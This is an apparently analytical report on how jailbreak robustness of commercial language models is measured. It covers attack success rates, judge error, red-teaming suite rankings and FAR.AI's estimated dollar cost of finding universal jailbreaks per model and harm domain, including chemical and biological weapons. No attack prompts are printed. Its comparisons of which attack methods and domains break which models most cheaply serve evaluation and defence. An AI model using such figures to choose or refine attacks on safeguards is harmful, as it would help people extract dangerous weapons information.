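Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, fitted a model of this kind to 52,272 human ratings. They sent 363 adversarial prompts to four commercial models in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. The prompts' effectiveness had a standard deviation of 1.74 in log-odds. If an average prompt breaks a model 10% of the time, one a standard deviation more effective would break it 39% of the time, and one a standard deviation less effective about 2% of the time. The four models differed less, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.0 to 1.2. Replacing some of the prompts could therefore change a headline score as much as replacing the model.

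One result is a tie that hides two opposite differences. In Spanish, GPT-5 had an ASR of 11.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 11.4%:

| | Text alone | With images | Spanish overall | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 10.5% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 18.1% |

Claude was weaker on text and GPT-5 on images, and the 95% interval for each difference excluded zero. The differences are small, but the two models weren't tied in English. The most vulnerable model also differed by language. It was Pixtral Large in English, at 50.5% against 31.2% for Qwen Omni, and Qwen Omni in Spanish, at 35.6% against 32.0% for Pixtral Large.

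Different people rated the replies in each language, which weakens the comparison. More lenient Spanish-speaking raters would lower every model's score but couldn't reverse the models' order, as Ford and colleagues argue, unless they were more lenient toward some models than others. The study also counted any reply rated above "not at all harmful" as a successful attack, so mildly harmful replies counted as much as dangerous ones.

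*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested the previous generation of the same four model families. With images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar attack success rates, at 7.0% and 8.4%, but on text alone GPT-4o's rate was about twice as high, at 30.1% against 14.3%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covered eight releases of similar models, found that every interaction between model and format was highly significant.

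However, none of these three analyses includes an interaction between model and attack strategy. They let the effect of images differ between models, but they assume that a strategy such as role play changes the log-odds by the same amount for every model. The Qwen and Claude–Gemini results above suggest that this assumption could be badly wrong. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* does let the effect of each image type differ between models. In one of its experiments, changing the image made a large difference to Gemma-3-4B and almost none to GPT-4o.

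When a model leaves out an interaction, the variation has to go somewhere, and it usually ends up in the residual, the part that the model doesn't explain. *GuidedBench* (2025) split the variation in ASR between the target model, the harmful topic and a residual, using several graders:

| Grader | Target model | Topic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedBench's own | 22.7% | 14.3% | 63.0% |
| HarmBench | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.5% |
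| StrongREJECT | 17.6% | 6.3% | 76.1% |
| Refusal keywords | 24.3% | 1.9% | 73.8% |

The paper interprets a large residual as a sign that a grader is missing real differences. That may be partly right, since refusal keywords barely reflect the topic. But the calculation has no term for different models being weak on different topics, so that variation is counted as residual too. Some of the 60–76% residual could therefore be information a buyer needs.

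Generalizability theory takes a similar approach. Psychologists developed it to work out how much of the variation in exam marks comes from the pupils, the questions or the examiners. A G-study estimates how much each source contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how precise other test designs would be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to AILuminate, another MLCommons safety benchmark, with three automated judges and 141 replies from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average, and disagreement between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. The D-study predicted that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%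 at nine times the cost.

In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the model under test accounted for more of the variation in safety scores than either the judge or the model asking the questions, so the judge is not always the largest source of variation. The study deliberately included models whose refusals had been removed, but the result held without them. Messing treated each reply as an item, so differences between the four models, and any interaction between model and kind of harm, count as variation between items. Each source's share of the variation always depends on which models, attacks and judges the researchers included, and on which terms they put in the statistical model.

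Few testers do any of this. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* notes that hierarchical statistical models are well established in the natural and social sciences but largely absent from AI evaluation.

### Small cells, arbitrary categories and unlucky worst cases

Splitting a benchmark into cells leaves little data in each. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories. If an attack succeeds on eight of the ten requests in a category, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate there runs from 49% to 94%. The percentages that Maple and colleagues give for plain requests are consistent with 192 replies per hazard, 24 from each of the eight systems. If so, the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies.

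Cells with no successful attacks also cause difficulty, because the log-odds of a zero success rate is minus infinity. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, one type of image never worked on Claude, so the statistical model estimated a very large difference between that type and the others. The paper treats this estimate as descriptive only.

Category boundaries are also partly a matter of taste. HarmBench separates cybercrime from illegal activities, although most cybercrime is illegal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* had GPT-4o sort AdvBench's requests into categories, with a rule that a specific category takes precedence over "illegal activities" when both fit. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) dropped espionage and tax evasion because they had only 18 and 26 attacks, and merged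 self-harm into hate speech. Moving a boundary can create or hide a weak category even when the model hasn't changed.

Testing more cells also raises the chance of a false alarm. Three attack families and six harm categories make 18 cells. If two models were identical and a tester ran an independent test at the 5% level in each cell, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

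Noise also makes the worst cell look worse than it is. If a model has a true ASR of 20% in all ten harm categories and a tester sends ten requests in each, the worst category will by chance show an average ASR of about 41%, twice the true rate. With 100 requests per category, the worst will show about 26%. A benchmark with more categories, or fewer requests in each, will therefore tend to report a higher worst-case ASR for the same model. One solution is to find the worst category using half of the requests and then measure its ASR on the other half. This isn't a serious problem for the three attack families in the Qwen comparison, because each rate is based on 200 requests and PAIR's 98% is 12 points above the next highest.

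Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend partial pooling. The estimate for each cell moves toward the overall average, and it moves further when the cell has less data. A simplified version of the calculation is

pooled estimate = overall rate + w × (cell rate − overall rate), where w = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n).

Here τ is the true spread between categories, p the overall rate and n the number of requests in the cell. Suppose the overall ASR is 60%, τ is 10 points and a category has an observed ASR of 80%. With ten requests, w is 0.29 and the pooled estimate is 66%. With 100 requests, w is 0.81 and the estimate is 76%. Luettgau and colleagues add that because one statistical model estimates every cell at once, the tester doesn't need a separate correction for multiple comparisons. They designed the toolkit for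 small samples, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

Pooling can make a poorly guarded category look safer than it is. If a model guards nine categories well but not the tenth, say chemical weapons, pooling will pull the estimate for the tenth toward the others. Testing more requests in the categories that matter most would correct this better than any formula.

### When an average is the right figure

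An average is the right summary for an attacker who doesn't know which method works best, such as someone who copies the first jailbreak they find online. If they are equally likely to find GCG, PAIR or JailBroken, their chances of success against the two Qwen models are the averages, 73% and 75%. An average is also less noisy than any of the individual scores it combines, which makes it useful for tracking one model across versions under a fixed set of attacks.

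An average is also the right figure for estimating how many harmful replies to expect when the mix of attacks is known. Suppose a provider's logs show that 80% of attacks use templates and 20% use automated rewriting. The expected success rate is 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 98% = 88% for Qwen3-4B and 81% for SafeRL. The weights have to come from the logs, because a benchmark's own average weights each attack type by how many prompts its designers wrote. In the benchmark of Ford and colleagues, 35% of the prompts use role play and 9% add noise or distractions, and nobody claims that real attackers use them in those proportions.

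Even a carefully measured mix of attacks can go out of date, because attackers drop methods that fail and share ones that work. If people discover that PAIR succeeds on 98% of requests to Qwen3-4B, more of them will use it, and the model's average attack success rate will move toward its worst case.

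## Do different red-teaming suites rank the same models the same way?

Rankings from different red-teaming suites match only loosely, judging from the few models tested by more than one. They differ most between suites that send a single fixed prompt and suites that let the attacker carry on a conversation. Several pairs of models tie on one kind of test but score far apart on the other. A model's rank also depends on whether its provider's filters were running, how the judge graded partial help, and how heavily the designers penalised refusals of harmless requests.

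### What each suite holds fixed

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares a model's replies to plain requests with its replies under attack. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) published 500 prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, written by experienced red teamers for the data company Scale AI. Two more suites appeared in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index built from five evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* collects the security company Gray Swan's own tests, including tests of how often jailbreaks get models to help with chemical or biological weapons.

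| Suite | Requests | Attacks | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Broad, from violent crime to intellectual property | Secret fixed prompts, one message each | Rise in unsafe replies under attack |
| FORTRESS | National security and public safety | Expert-written prompts, one message each | Average harmfulness of replies, from 0 to 100 |
| Artificial Analysis | Harms that nearly everyone condemns | Four public test sets, plus one built on common jailbreak techniques | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
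| Gray Swan | Chemical or biological weapons | Private jailbreaks, as single messages and conversations | Chance of a break in one attempt |

The suites' headline figures aren't interchangeable. FORTRESS pairs each prompt with four to seven yes/no questions about whether the reply contains particular kinds of dangerous detail. Three language models judge each reply, and its harm score is the percentage of questions on which most of them vote yes. The average risk score is the mean of these harm scores over all prompts. Two models could tie at 20 if one fully answered one prompt in five and refused the rest, while the other gave a fifth of the dangerous detail every time. The first would be far more useful to most attackers.

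Two tests can use the same requests differently. Kaiyom and colleagues send HarmBench's requests to models as written, while Mazeika and colleagues wrap them in attacks, and the two groups use different judges. A "HarmBench score" can therefore come from either plain requests or attacks. Toolkits that let testers choose the parts add to the confusion. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 ways of judging, or 10,469 ways to combine one of each.

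Suites also differ in how they treat prompts that some providers' filters block before the model sees them. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero, whereas the cloud company Ubicloud leaves blocked prompts out of its safety scores and reports them separately. Suppose a provider blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model fully answers 12 of the other 60. Scale AI's method gives a risk score of 12, and Ubicloud's gives a failure rate of 20%. Both are defensible, since the first measures the whole service and the second measures only the model behind the filter. But Scale AI also doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so a provider that blocked everything would look perfect, with a risk score of zero and no recorded over-refusals.

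Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This imitates a motivated attacker, who can leave out the classifier when running a downloaded model but can't remove the one on a company's servers. The method is sensible for estimating what attackers face, but an open-weight model could rank below a proprietary one solely because of the classifiers, even if the two models' own training is equally good.

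### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported that in version 0.5, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. For five systems that also accept images, the average drop was 25.27 points. The same judge grades replies with and without the attack, so a change of judge can't cause this drop, called the Resilience Gap.

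The average of 7.57 points that Maple and colleagues report for version 1.0 can't show progress since the earlier version. It covers only eight open-weight systems, and MLCommons had planned more attacks and a more accurate judge for version 1.0.

The gap has a drawback when people use it to rank models. A model that is already unsafe on plain requests has less to lose, so it can have a small gap and look resilient. Results from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, illustrate this. They ran five models on five safety benchmarks, and then on 100 harmful requests under each of 30 published attacks:

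| Model | Safe on benchmarks | Safe under attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 46.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 20.2 |

The two halves use different requests, so the drop isn't a true Resilience Gap, but the arithmetic is the same. Grok has by far the smallest drop because its score was so low to begin with. GPT-5.2's drop is nearly twice as large, but it is still the safer model under attack, so a buyer needs the attacked rate as well as the gap.

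MLCommons' grades are even harder to compare over time. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade on AILuminate, the plain-request half of the comparison, means that a system is no riskier than a reference group of current models. If the reference group improves, a model's grade can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

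ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)].

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the table above, GPT-5.2 is first and Qwen3-VL fourth in both rankings. Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro drops one place, Doubao drops two, and Grok climbs three, from last to second. That gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 9) / (5 × 24) = 0.3.

One of the five benchmarks tests social bias rather than refusal. Removing it changes the models' benchmark ranking but leaves the correlation at 0.3, while removing Grok raises the correlation to 0.8. In their summary, Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or near last on every measure, which doesn't fit their results under attack. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about a third of the time, so the 0.3 is weak evidence of a general pattern.

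*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, provides a larger sample. The researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 proprietary models, and also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model's replies. Without two small versions of GPT-5.4, the rank correlation between the two tests is between 0.5 and 0.63, depending on the order of four Claude models that all failed on 2–4% of the single prompts.

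Amazon's Nova models account for much of the disagreement. Nova Lite and Nova Micro failed on about 64% and 65% of single prompts, but on only 29% and 31% of multi-turn attacks. A multi-turn attacker could open with the same single prompt, so a gap this large suggests the two tests used quite different prompts. Some of the reordering may therefore come from the prompts rather than the extra turns.

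Three models appear in both studies. The table gives their rates of unsafe replies or successful attacks, with Ma and colleagues' plain requests taken from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions:

| Model | SORRY-Bench (Ma) | Single prompts (Cisco) | 30 attacks (Ma) | Conversations (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 4.7% | 45.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.0% | 18.1% | 58.8% | 73.4% |
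| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39.3% | 24.0% or 34.2% | 53.6% | 43.5% or 88.3% |

Conley and Chang ran Grok with its reasoning mode on and off, so it has two figures in each Cisco column. The lower figure is with reasoning on. In the first two columns, both studies rank GPT-5.2 first, Gemini second and Grok third. In the last two, GPT-5.2 is still first, but Grok moves ahead of Gemini in both studies if its reasoning mode is on. Two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six, but this is the pattern we would expect if the kind of attack affects a ranking more than which laboratory runs the test. With reasoning off, Grok drops to last place in conversation, so a ranking can also depend on a setting that users may not know about.

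### Pairs that tie on one test and separate on another

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba, both gave safe replies to 406 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. They also tied on StrongREJECT, at 96.67%. Every StrongREJECT score in the study is a multiple of one sixtieth, so the study probably used 60 of the test's 313 requests. Under the 30 attacks, however, GPT-5.2 gave safe replies 54.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL did so 33.4% of the time.

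Each model's 3,000 replies under attack come from only 100 requests, so they aren't 3,000 independent pieces of evidence. But even if all 30 replies to each request got the same verdict, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be 13.4 points, smaller than the measured difference of 20.8 points.

The judge, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard, is a bigger concern. It labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's attacked replies as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have labelled at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. For Qwen3-VL, that share was at least 8.7%. A model can refuse and then help anyway, but some of these labels are probably mistakes. If many are, the true gap between the models is probably wider than 20.8 points.

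Conley and Chang's results contain two more pairs of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of single prompts and GPT-5.4 on 2.74%, a difference of 0.55 points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.96. In conversation, their failure rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Each model had roughly 97 conversations, with several attacks in each. Even if each conversation counts as only one data point, the margin of error is at most 10.6 points, less than the 13.5-point difference.

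The other pair differed more in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed on 34.05% and 34.15% of single prompts, so those scores give almost no basis for choosing between them. In conversation, attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against Nova 2 Lite, the lowest rate of any model in the study, and 88.30% of the time against Grok, the highest.

Cisco sells security products for AI, and Conley and Chang took the verdicts from the company's own testing pipeline without rechecking them. Their figures are also for models without the filters or system prompts of a finished product. These limitations are unlikely to account for an 80-point difference between two tied models, but they make the smaller gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 less certain.

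In each of these pairs, one group ran both tests. For a pair that separates between suites run by different organisations, the best candidates are among the newest models:

| Model | FORTRESS risk score | Chemical (Gray Swan) | Biological (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.43 ± 1.35 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.24 ± 1.87 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16.00 ± 1.51 | 2.3% | 3.3% |

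Astra and Neon score within error on FORTRESS, but jailbreaks succeeded against Neon about four times as often as against Astra for chemical weapons and about twice as often for biological weapons. The chemical weapons gap would be outside sampling error if each rate is based on more than about 140 independent attempts. Sol ranks behind Neon on FORTRESS but ahead of it on both of Gray Swan's tests, although their FORTRESS difference is also within error. Three models are too few for a correlation to mean much.

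It isn't clear why Astra and Neon differ on Gray Swan's tests but not on FORTRESS. FORTRESS covers political violence and financial crime as well as weapons, and sends one message at a time, while Gray Swan's tests cover one topic and include conversations. Either difference could be the reason. Ties on FORTRESS are very common among recent models. If the ± figures are 95% margins, as their size suggests, about 20 other models on Scale AI's leaderboard are within sampling error of Astra.

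A gap between two models on one suite can also nearly disappear on another. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave while working as agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted successful attacks in 5.89% of chats with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 6.49% of chats with its smaller Llama 3.3 70B. On FORTRESS, their risk scores are 20.61 and 44.79. The larger model was much better at refusing fixed prompts about weapons and crime, but people who could keep adjusting their attacks succeeded against it nearly as often as against the smaller one, at least on agents' tasks.

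### How a composite score produces ties

To avoid rewarding blanket refusal, Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first. Any such combined score can be the same for a robust model that refuses too many harmless requests and a less robust one that answers more of them.

FORTRESS keeps the two measures apart. It pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a robbery instead of a plan to repeat it, and reports the share of harmless prompts refused as an over-refusal score. Two older models from the 2025 paper make a good example. The last three rows use the formula

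composite = w × (100 − risk score) + (1 − w) × (100 − over-refusal score),

where w is the weight on safety. The weights are illustrative, not those of Artificial Analysis:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 14.09 | 21.69 |
| Over-refusal score | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| Composite, w = 1/2 | 82.1 | 86.6 |
| Composite, w = 2/3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Composite, w = 3/4 | 84.0 | 82.4 |

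The two models tie when w is about 0.69. At that weight, o1's 16.6-point advantage on harmless prompts offsets its 7.6-point disadvantage on harmful ones, even though its risk score is 54% higher than Claude's. A small change in w can put either model ahead.

The composite score is a poor guide to exploitability because it includes how a model handles harmless requests, which doesn't matter to an attacker. It is more useful to a company for which refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones are both problems, such as a pharmacy chain whose staff ask about poisons for good reasons. Even that company learns more from two separate scores, which show which model is cautious and which is compliant.

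Some composites include properties that have even less to do with attackers. Ubicloud gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting instructions hidden in outside content, protecting data, and staying faithful to source material. A model could therefore score 30 points lower than a rival on resisting jailbreaks and make up the difference by scoring 30 points higher on faithfulness to source material.

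Agreement between a composite index and one of its component tests is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. The Artificial Analysis index includes a version of FORTRESS, so doing well on FORTRESS helps a model's index score. The two rankings will therefore tend to agree even if the index's other tests rank the models differently.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

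In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported testing 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Commercial models with several layers of protection might do better, since these were research defences and the attackers had plenty of computing power. Even so, a near-zero score against fixed attacks isn't evidence of near-zero exploitability, and a tie between two such scores is almost no guide to what a capable attacker could do.

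Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this among their 30 attacks. Fixed templates had limited success, whereas automated attacks that adapted over several turns worked consistently on all five models. Developers have had years to train models against well-known templates.

Defenders of fixed suites can reasonably reply that these suites are small enough to run on every new model, that anyone with the prompts can repeat them, and that every model faces the same test. Adaptive tests do worse on all three counts. In the contest Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, or roughly 219,000 per model, compared with FORTRESS's 500 public prompts. Another contest with different people wouldn't produce quite the same figures.

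The contest's results also depend on who took part. Participants broke a model 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates combine attempts by skilled attackers with attempts by many people who never succeeded. If the best attackers spent more of their time on one model, its rate would rise even if it were no easier to break. In the 2025 contest, two models were added near the end, so people had less time to find their weaknesses.

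Fixed prompts can still be unfair, however. Knight and colleagues point out that prompts developed by attacking particular models tend to work better on those models and similar ones, so they spread their attacks roughly evenly across models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. Five open-weight models not used to develop the prompts got results broadly in line with the rest, which suggests that this approach worked reasonably well.

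Even a fair set of prompts becomes outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a risk score of 12.96 ± 2.34 on Scale AI's current leaderboard, which ties it with GPT-6.2 Astra at 13.43. It got this score partly by refusing a fifth of harmless prompts. The tie is weak evidence that determined attackers today would find the two models equally hard to break, because the red teamers tried their ideas out on the models of spring 2025 and had no chance to look for weaknesses in Astra.

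Much of this conflict goes away if testers hold the attacker constant instead of the prompts. An automated attacker with a set number of turns and a set budget can adapt to each model while still giving all of them the same test, as Jain and colleagues did with their 15-round attacks on agents. This costs more than sending 500 prompts but far less than a contest, and others can rerun it. A test with only one attacker still favours models that happen to resist it, so testers need several attackers and need to replace them regularly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks from contests, which helps keep the attacks current but makes outside checks harder.

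A strong enough attack also creates ties. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL were 20.8 points apart when scores were averaged over all attacked replies. When Ma and colleagues counted a request as safe only if the model withstood the three most effective attacks, the two models scored 37% and 27%. When the model had to withstand all 30, they scored 6% and 0%, and none of the five models tested did better than 6%. These stricter scores use each attack's original judge, so part of the change may come from grading. Once attackers can get almost anything out of every model, attack success rates are too similar to separate the models, but differences in the effort required can still do so. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models by what it costs to break them.

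## How much does it cost to break each model?

Trying every combination will eventually open both a four-digit lock and a six-digit one, but the first takes at most 10,000 tries and the second up to a million. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor, and they judge the system by whether a realistic attacker could put in that much effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues want testers of language models to do the same. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article on the first request and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If a benchmark allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

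Researchers have measured this effort in money, in experts' time and in computation.

### Prices for four commercial models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models for FAR.AI in the summer of 2026. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 static attacks. A program drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the other 500.

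The 360 harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks), with 72 requests in each. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

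| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one domain. The cost is the random search's total usage fees divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Chance can't explain the difference between Grok and Gemini, since the 95% intervals are 50 to 80 per 1,000 for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini.

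The red teamer's combinations worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. The red teamer's list also narrowed the gap between the two models: an attacker choosing combinations at random needs about 3.5 times as many attempts to break Gemini as to break Grok, but one using the list needs only 1.7 times as many. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

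The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A reply counted as a success only if automated judges found that it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of failures but missed 23.6% of successes. With those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The true miss rate may be higher, because the team rechecked only the human labels that disagreed with the judges, which could only raise the judges' measured accuracy.

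The judges' miss rate on the two strongest models is unknown. The labelled replies included 200 from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a confirmed success, so they can't be used to measure how often the judges miss one.

### How FAR.AI worked out the prices

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and the average cost doesn't show whether a model has many separate weaknesses or one weakness that turns up in many combinations. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order. This attacker screens each one on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, and stops at the first combination that passes. The 103 comes from a power calculation like those for comparing two models. It is the number of requests needed to tell a success rate of 85% from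 one of 75%, with a 5% chance of a false pass and 80% power. The expected price is

price = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N/W) × r.

Here c is the cost of one query, s is the share of combinations that pass the screen, N is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, r, penalizes near-duplicates and is 1 if the working combinations have nothing in common.

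Suppose a query costs 2 cents, one combination in ten survives the screen, and one in 100 passes both tests. Each combination then takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, which cost 35 cents. The attacker tries about 100 combinations to find one that passes, for a total of $35. If r is 3, the total is $105. An attacker who skipped the screen would send 103 queries for every combination and pay about six times as much.

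The penalty for near-duplicates is open to question. In a random search through a fixed list, ten similar jailbreaks are as easy to stumble on as ten different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix all ten with one patch. The modelled prices are:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
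| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5, included ten for biology. Grok 4.5 had none for biology, but in each of the other domains it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

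The ranking of domains depends on the method. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at an average cost of $24. In the modelled prices, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates. The statement also says the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, but the technical report requires success in only one domain, and no attack was universal for biology.

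### What "over $14,200" means

When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, its upper limit at 95% confidence under the rule of three. An attacker would then have to try at least N/3 combinations on average, or about 333 if N is 1,000.

This bound depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If the team had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the bound would be ten times higher, even though the models would be the same. It is also a bound on the average, so an attacker could succeed much sooner. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100.

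The $14,200 bound looks too high for an attacker who screens. On a model where nearly every combination fails the screen, skipping it should raise the cost about 13 times, from eight queries per combination to 103. But the bound is the same with or without the screen, and the same for all four models, even though their usage fees differ. It therefore seems to be based on a full test of every combination at one common price. If so, the matching bound for an attacker who screens would be nearer $1,100. That is about 11 times the cost of Grok's cheapest domain and 3.6 times that of Gemini's, whereas FAR.AI describes the spread as more than a hundredfold.

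The jailbreak counts are better evidence than the dollar bound because they don't depend on any of this. If none of 500 expert-guided attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the true success rate is probably below 0.6%, compared with 46% for Gemini. On average, an attacker would need about two such attacks to break Gemini and probably at least 167 to break GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The same requests without an attack

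Timm and colleagues also sent all 360 requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies was a success. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

GPT and Gemini tie on plain requests, with a pass rate of 99.7%. This comparison is cleaner than those in the previous section because it used the same requests and judges with and without an attack. One failure in 360 is consistent with a true failure rate between 0.05% and 1.6%, so the two models may not be exactly equal. But a buyer could not tell from such a small difference that nearly half of an expert's attacks are universal jailbreaks on one model and none are on the other.

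All four models had perfect scores in chemistry, answering none of the 72 requests in ten tries. Yet the modelled price of breaking both Grok and Gemini is lowest in chemistry. Some of the chemical requests have legitimate uses, and the judges made more false positives there than elsewhere (7.6%), but that error rate can't make a failed attack pass a 75% threshold.

The plain requests did show that Grok was the weakest model. For the 15 requests that Grok answered, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak and only has to pay for asking up to ten times.

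### Minutes, hours and weeks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both eventually answered requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the older one in ten minutes because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The newer one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

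Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. One model took about five hours on biological misuse but ten minutes on other kinds of harm, so a single time for a whole model could be as misleading as a single success rate.

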